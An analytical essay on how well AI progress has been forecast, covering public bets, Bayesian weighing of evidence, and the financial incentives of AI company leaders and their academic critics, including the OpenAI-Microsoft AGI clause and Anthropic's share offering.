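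Marcus also offered to bet against Musk's date of 2025, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't accept this bet either, and he would have lost it.

Miles Brundage did accept a bet with Gary Marcus, and their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91 per cent confident of winning (20,000/22,000). However, both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The judges can count a task as feasible if it needs about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, which helps Brundage, but by Marcus's count in September AI had managed none of the ten.

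In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus says that nearly all his predictions since 2001 about the limits of neural networks have held true, and many do seem to have. But most were predictions that AI would *not* do some difficult thing by a certain date, and it is easy to build a good record that way. If each of ten possible breakthroughs has a 20 per cent chance of happening within a year, someone who predicts against all ten will be right about eight of them on average, without knowing which ones will happen.

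### LeCun's table

LeCun's prediction was bolder, because he said that no amount of scaling would help. In January 2022, he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

In 2023, GPT-4 could easily answer questions like LeCun's about whether an object on a table moves with the table. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, four months before the interview, so the data probably didn't include his example. GPT-4 was also trained on some images, so its success doesn't fully refute his claim about text. But the simplest explanation is that he underestimated how much a model can learn from text. Even if no text says that objects move with tables, a model could infer it from thousands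 of descriptions of trays, carts and ships.

LeCun's failed prediction about the table matters more to the dispute over scaling than Musk's missed dates do, because it was about what a method could learn, which is what the two sides disagree about. His wider claim, that text can't teach a system enough to work in a kitchen, has not been disproved, but he had offered the table as an obvious example of it.

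### Mathematics surprised almost everyone

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. AI solved a problem of that difficulty in 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

Mathematicians were surprised as well. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write papers good enough for a leading journal within five years, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt gave odds of three to one, implying he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25 per cent chance. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded with more than three and a half years left.

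Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, saying in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Marcus called a forecast Schmidt made that July "pure fantasy". Schmidt's timeline may have been a few months too short, but Marcus was much further off.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Comparing the forecasts of whole groups is more useful than quoting individuals, because selective quotation can make either side look foolish. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included himself in the comparison, and most of the questions he discusses come from the Forecasting Research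 Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
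| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd compares each central forecast with the result, and for his own forecasts he also checks whether the result fell within the range he gave. Three results did, and the two forecasts that missed were both much too slow. He overestimated once, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

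He blames part of his error on the way scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and so does going from 10 to 20 per cent. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 40 per cent a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 33. The rise to 94 per cent over the next nine months multiplied them by more than 20. Measured by odds, progress was fairly steady. A forecaster who expected the score to gain a similar number of percentage points each year would have predicted far too low a score.

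His verdict on company leaders is looser, because they mostly gave their dates in interviews and essays. He says it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A year's delay hardly matters for a forecast about code, but tripling the "one to two years" that Amodei gave in January 2026 would extend it to as late as 2032.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

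*2025 in AI predictions* found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, which is nearly the opposite of Todd's conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger supports this finding, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast, made in a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The results probably differ mainly because the forecasts were gathered differently. *2025 in AI predictions* collects statements that people chose to make, and notes that people who volunteer striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Everyone on a panel answers the same question, so cautious people have to give a number too. Todd's approach therefore better shows what whole groups believed, while the other two better show how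 far to trust a dramatic announcement.

Todd had less freedom to pick convenient questions than most people who write about forecasts, because the institute had set the questions in advance. He also reports that the cautious forecasters have so far been right about the lack of large effects on GDP and employment. But his examples lean heavily towards mathematics, programming and revenue. Reasoning models improved surprisingly fast at tasks with checkable answers, and three of the five rows in the table all partly reflect that improvement. None of the five covers housework, learning a job over several months or judging a research proposal, the abilities skeptics still say are missing. Revenue is also an awkward measure, because companies differ on whether to count sales through partners in full.

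People who expected extremely rapid progress were too optimistic, though not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace described in their own *AI 2027* scenario. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Revenue, however, exceeded their prediction. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

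### Older predictions of human-level AI

Progress over 18 months is much easier to forecast than the date of AGI, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that date. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whichever decade they were made in. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

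This study can't show that experts do no better than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala couldn't check most of the predictions against the outcome. In 2016 Katja Grace also found, and they agreed, that their comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. They had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person reached a date as recording whether that person was an expert. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years is still a good reason for caution about dates that stay a fixed distance away, like Musk's.

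Researchers have done better on narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts of 32 specific milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with what had happened by 2023, and judged them "just right" overall. But even famous researchers can get narrow questions wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice but not his claim about accuracy, since hospitals can need more radiologists even if a program reads some scans better.

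### What a good record is worth

Company leaders have earned some trust in their predictions about the next year or so of AI progress, while superforecasters have lost some. A large forecasting survey shows why this doesn't mean the leaders are right about AGI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, but they expected revenue at the three leading companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and they did no better than those who expected it later. Some people give a late date because they think test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, so they can predict the scores well and still disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that AGI is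 decades away without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief, makes the point more exactly:

P(S | G) = P(S) × P(G | S) / [P(S) × P(G | S) + P(not S) × P(G | not S)]

- S is the claim that scaling is sufficient for AGI, and P(S) is the probability one gave it beforehand.
- G is the rapid progress on benchmarks and revenue since early 2025.
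- P(G | S) is how likely that progress was if scaling is sufficient, and P(G | not S) how likely it was if scaling is not.

Suppose somebody gives scaling a 25 per cent chance of leading to AGI and thinks rapid progress was 80 per cent likely if scaling is sufficient. If they think rapid progress was also 60 per cent likely otherwise, because models can improve a lot at mathematics and code without becoming general, seeing it should raise their estimate only to 31 per cent. If they think it was just 20 per cent likely otherwise, their estimate should rise to 57 per cent. Progress over the last 18 months is therefore strong evidence against skeptics who expected a stall, but only weak evidence against those who expected gains to continue where a machine can check the answer.

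Company leaders also see their own unreleased models months before anyone else. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that AI would soon produce new insights, OpenAI was a few weeks from announcing a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. This access helps them forecast the next year, but it helps much less in predicting whether a method will eventually stop improving models.

Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and there are especially few about methods. Two unresolved forecasts about methods disagree. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use present language models as the central component of an AI system. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expects that even in 2035 AI will rely on ideas already in use, namely transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning.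 If laboratories are still building on language models in January 2030, LeCun will have been wrong about how long the models would remain in use, though he could still be right that they will never reach human-level intelligence.

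## Incentives on each side

LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and McGrew helped build OpenAI's language models. Nobody can yet check their forecasts about which methods will lead to AGI, so it is tempting to judge the forecasts by what each man stands to gain.

### What companies gain from short timelines

Many academics think company leaders predict AGI because it is good for business. Kersting told Barfield in March 2025 that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought warnings about dangerous AI served the same purpose, because a company that presents itself as the only safe operator makes everyone else dependent on it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In a passage quoted by Voices of VR, they call "AI" itself a marketing term and say that sellers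 profit when people believe their products are similar to humans.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, so customers or new investors would have to provide roughly $670 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), based on a September copy of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic is betting on AI to change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. The share sale could value the company at more than $2 trillion.

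Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence, but the figures don't quite support that. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or about $7.4 billion of profit a year. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, a $2 trillion company has to earn $80 billion a year, about 11 times as much. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in that quarter alone, so a few years of rapidly growing software sales could be enough. Investors must still believe the growth will last, and a forecast of powerful AI within two years gives them one reason to.

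Some shareholders could also profit directly from that belief. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell some of their shares in the offering. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Parekh (2026) writes in his newsletter that OpenAI will probably follow next year. Amodei, Musk and Altman have therefore all had reason this year to care about what investors expect from AI.

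Short timelines may help with hiring too. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher is more likely to turn down such an offer if she thinks her employer is about to build AGI and her shares will then be worth far more. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Customers have less reason to care about forecasts, because they can try the product. Reuters reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue last year and that many large clients have no long-term contract. If a rival released a better model, those clients could leave regardless of what Amodei had predicted about 2027.

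AI companies also seek government support. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House said powerful AI would arrive during the current Administration. It also asked the White House to aim for 50 gigawatts of extra electricity for AI by 2027 and to tighten controls on chip exports. Both requests sound more urgent if the technology is two years away. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, with President Trump at the White House, and described it as critical on the path to AGI.

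These incentives can affect the outcome as well as the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted that rate as a target, and Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A confident forecast could bring AGI closer in the same way, but only if present methods can reach it.

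### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI once had a more specific reason to announce that AGI had arrived. From 2019 it licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces how the terms changed.

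| Date | What depended on AGI | How the companies would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence, which covered only earlier technology | OpenAI's judgement |
| 2023, according to press reports | Microsoft's licence | Whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's declaration, which an independent panel had to verify |
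| April 2026 | Neither the product licence (to 2032) nor the revenue share (to 2030) | No decision needed |

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, the revenue share would have ended once the panel verified AGI. Press reports put that share at 20 per cent, so on annual revenue of $30 billion, ending it would have saved OpenAI $6 billion a year. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

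However, OpenAI couldn't have collected that money just by talking about AGI. It would have had to pass the profit test under the 2023 terms and convince the panel under the later ones. Talk of AGI could still have strengthened its bargaining position by making Microsoft's rights look less secure. This last point is conjecture, since the companies negotiated in private.

Microsoft had the opposite incentive, because its rights depended on AGI not having arrived. In February 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel that claiming to have reached an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may have believed this, but the view also served Microsoft's interests.

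In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's access to its research methods, so a small part of the arrangement may survive, but the main financial reward for declaring AGI is gone.

After the clause ended, Brockman spoke more boldly about AGI than most OpenAI executives had before. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘Lots More Apples & Oranges’ in AI* that Brockman closed the September launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". The contract can't be the reason for that remark, but he did have a new product to promote.

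### Evidence that the leaders mean it

Several leaders held similar views before there was much money in them. In 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI published its charter, with AGI as its central aim, in April 2018, more than a year before Microsoft first invested.

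Private messages are better evidence of what company leaders believe than public statements, because they weren't written to impress the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that one of the company's goals was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They were arguing with Musk over who would control OpenAI, so they had their own motives, but the argument makes little sense unless they thought AGI was a real possibility.

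This history rules out the simplest accusation, that executives made up their belief in AGI to raise money. But investors may still have given the most money to the people with the boldest expectations, and those people may have become less willing to reconsider those expectations once hundreds of billions of dollars depended on them.

Company leaders have also done things that cost them money, although most of these reveal more about their principles than about when they expect AGI. Amodei wrote in January that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge makes greed a weaker explanation, but they could still enjoy the influence, since a company that the founders own will hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Anthropic also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan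 (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that the company warns in its filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm". The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for a stated principle, but a company could do the same even if it expected AGI to be decades away.

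Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown is more relevant, since it implies that he expects powerful AI fairly soon. But Anthropic has given up little by making it so far. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company won't slow down on its own, and a pause that applied to everyone would leave it among the leading AI companies.

Some of the strongest evidence about whether financial incentives explain predictions of AGI comes from people who risked losing money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have known that it would. He still expected AGI soon when he went on to lead the *AI 2027* project, so owning shares in a company building it wasn't the only reason for his view.

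### Do warnings help sales?

Kersting treats warnings of catastrophe as part of the sales pitch, but LeCun described such warnings as bad marketing in an October interview (Constantin, 2026). He also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that people within the company share this concern. It also says that there may be no insurer able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so these warnings are not advertising, and they don't reliably show what executives believe.

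The filing's tone is more revealing than the list. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, as Nolan notes, but Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. If warnings attracted investors, one would expect more of them in a document written to sell shares. Warnings could still help with recruits or politicians. Companies may also exaggerate danger to win regulation that burdens smaller rivals, but that is a guess about their motives.

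Many employees seem to share the leaders' expectations. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September that staff at the laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such beliefs are hard to explain as a public relations campaign, but they aren't independent confirmation, because employees usually own shares and work with people who think the same way.

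### What academics have at stake

University researchers have much less computing power than companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower.

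Limited computing power could bias academics against scaling in two ways. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model have a reason to work on ideas that don't need one, and may come to think those ideas matter more. Academics also usually see new models only after release, so their impression of what AI can do may be months out of date. At the recent pace of progress, that seriously hinders forecasting the next year, though it matters less for judging whether a method has a basic flaw.

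Researchers who apply for grants to study a different method have to argue that current methods fall short. Someone who has spent 20 years on symbolic reasoning would lose a good deal if language models turned out to be enough for AGI. Anyone who has publicly doubted the models would also have to admit a mistake. People who have promised AGI by a certain date risk embarrassment too, although Musk has moved his date without much harm to his career.

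Some people suspect that academics also resent a technology that could devalue their expertise. This is conjecture, and it is less plausible for AI researchers than for most professors, since the boom has made their skills extremely valuable. Ahmed and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America were going into industry by 2020.

Large technology companies also fund academics. In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from these companies. If funding determined opinion, many professors would probably share the companies' optimism.

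No published study seems to have tested whether funding changes what AI researchers think about AGI or scaling. The surveys comparing industry and academic researchers found mostly small differences, but they recorded employers, not grants or shareholdings. The best evidence of such an effect comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer had favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often than other studies. That is a good reason to expect funding to have some influence on AI researchers too, although testing a drug is quite different from predicting the future of a technology.

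### Critics with companies of their own

All four of the leading academic-minded critics have had a commercial interest in another approach. LeCun has the largest, through AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes it as one of the best-funded bets against the industry's main approach. A headline from the Chinese outlet DoNews gives its valuation as $3.5 billion and lists Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. If larger language models reached human-level AI first, investors would lose much of their reason to back AMI.

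Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning start-up that Uber bought in 2016. In 2019 he co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI with Rodney Brooks, who later chaired the AAAI report's chapter on hype. Marcus also writes books and a popular newsletter about the failings of AI. Chollet has his own start-up, Ndea, and Sutton joined John Carmack's start-up, Keen Technologies, in 2023.

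LeCun's history counts in his favour, as Legg's and Altman's do in theirs. In January 2022, when he worked for Meta and had no start-up to promote, he was already saying that text would never be enough. He kept saying it while Meta spent heavily on its own language models. His opinion led to the start-up, though the start-up now gives him more to lose by changing his mind.

Investors now also put large sums into other kinds of AI. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reports that Emulate, a new company developing world models, was seeking up to $700 million in September. The same month, World Labs (2026) announced that it would join the chipmaker AMD. World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who works on AI that understands three-dimensional space, is to become AMD's chief scientist. Sutskever, who doesn't think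 scaling is enough, raised $1 billion for his start-up in 2024, when it had no product. Nvidia invests in AMI and supplies the language-model companies, so it can profit whichever approach works, as long as that approach needs a lot of chips.

Anthropic has raised about 137 times as much as AMI, so much more money depends on people believing in language models than on people doubting them. But a stake in a $3.5 billion company is enough to give an individual a conflict of interest.

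### People join the side they already believe in

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that optimists are more likely to choose company jobs. That alone could make company staff and academics disagree sharply, even if money never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 newly qualified researchers think scaling will lead to AGI and 700 do not. If 30 per cent of the believers and 5 per cent of the doubters join leading AI companies, the companies hire 90 believers and 35 doubters. Without anyone changing their mind, believers then make up 72 per cent of the researchers at the companies but only 24 per cent of the other researchers, a gap of 48 percentage points.

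Researchers continue to sort themselves by opinion after they are hired. LeCun left Meta to pursue a different method, and each departure like his makes the views of a company's remaining staff more uniform. Similarly, a university researcher who becomes convinced that the largest models matter most has a strong reason to leave for a company that can train them.

Separating selection from an employer's influence would require asking the same researchers about AGI before they take a job and again a few years later. Without such a survey, agreement among a company's staff is mainly evidence of what kind of person works there, and it does not show that money has changed their views.

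Selection does not remove disagreement within organisations, either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

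odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a chief executive would say "AGI is near" 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because saying so helps the company either way. The statement would then be weak evidence, since it is only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. It would raise a listener's belief from 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) to 60 per cent (odds of 1.5 to 1).

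The table applies the same formula to other invented cases.

| What the listener hears | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive says AGI is near | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The executive declines to say so | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Someone with less at stake says AGI is near | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A critic with a rival company says AGI is not near | 60% | 90% | 40% |

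An executive who declines to say that AGI is near provides much more information than one who says it is, because executives have an incentive to say so. For the same reason, forecast revisions that go against the forecaster's own interest deserve attention. Hassabis gave a later date in January 2026 than he had a year before, though he has since moved to an earlier one. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, although his best-known work has "2027" in its title.

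Agreement among several leaders may add little evidence. If four executives reached their views independently, each with a ratio of 1.5, the odds would rise to about 5 to 1, or 84 per cent. If they were all repeating the same view, their four statements would count as one, and the probability would stay at 60 per cent. The actual probability is somewhere in between, since Sarma and colleagues warn that AI laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives and so may make the same mistakes.

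The executive's and the critic's statements in the table cancel exactly, so someone who starts at 50 per cent and hears both ends up back at 50 per cent. Only the evidence and arguments can then help them decide.

Forecasters with no financial interest can also be wrong. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Most of them had no AI company to promote, but their forecast was far too pessimistic.

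### Motives do not refute arguments

Motives matter most when a listener has to take the speaker's word for something. Anthropic gained a great deal of prestige from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has to take its word that the proof is correct, because anyone can run the checking program. Similarly, Amodei's argument from METR's time horizons depends on whether METR's measurements are accurate and whether the trend will continue. Showing that he is about to become much richer does not address either question.

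Benchmark scores require more trust. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This is a good reason to want tests that developers cannot see, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Claims about what happens inside a company require the most trust. Sarma and colleagues note that evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes largely from laboratory staff, who have an incentive to emphasise the effect, while the best data remain private. Outside assessments can help. Williams cites one that METR published in November, which found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.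 A reader can give that finding more weight than the same claim from Amodei, although METR still depended on Anthropic for access.

Motives also affect which true things people publish. A company can report only its models' successes, and a critic can report only their failures. The overall picture may then be misleading even if each item is accurate, so checking individual claims isn't enough.

Williams, a philosopher skeptical of the boldest forecasts, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who make them as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that didn't work. He points out that AI companies have built a huge industry on technology that works in many fields. Respected AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records also take superintelligence seriously, including many who don't work for the companies. This is a good answer to the charge of fraud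 but a weaker one to the charge of exaggeration, since a company can sell an excellent product and still be wrong about what the next one will do.

Williams calls his position responsible skepticism, and none of his reasoning for it depends on who profits from AI. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle reproduce any human ability. He doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superhuman at nearly everything and then transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that extraordinary changes are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence. He admits that no argument he knows settles the matter, and concludes that skeptics must allow that the enthusiasts may be right.
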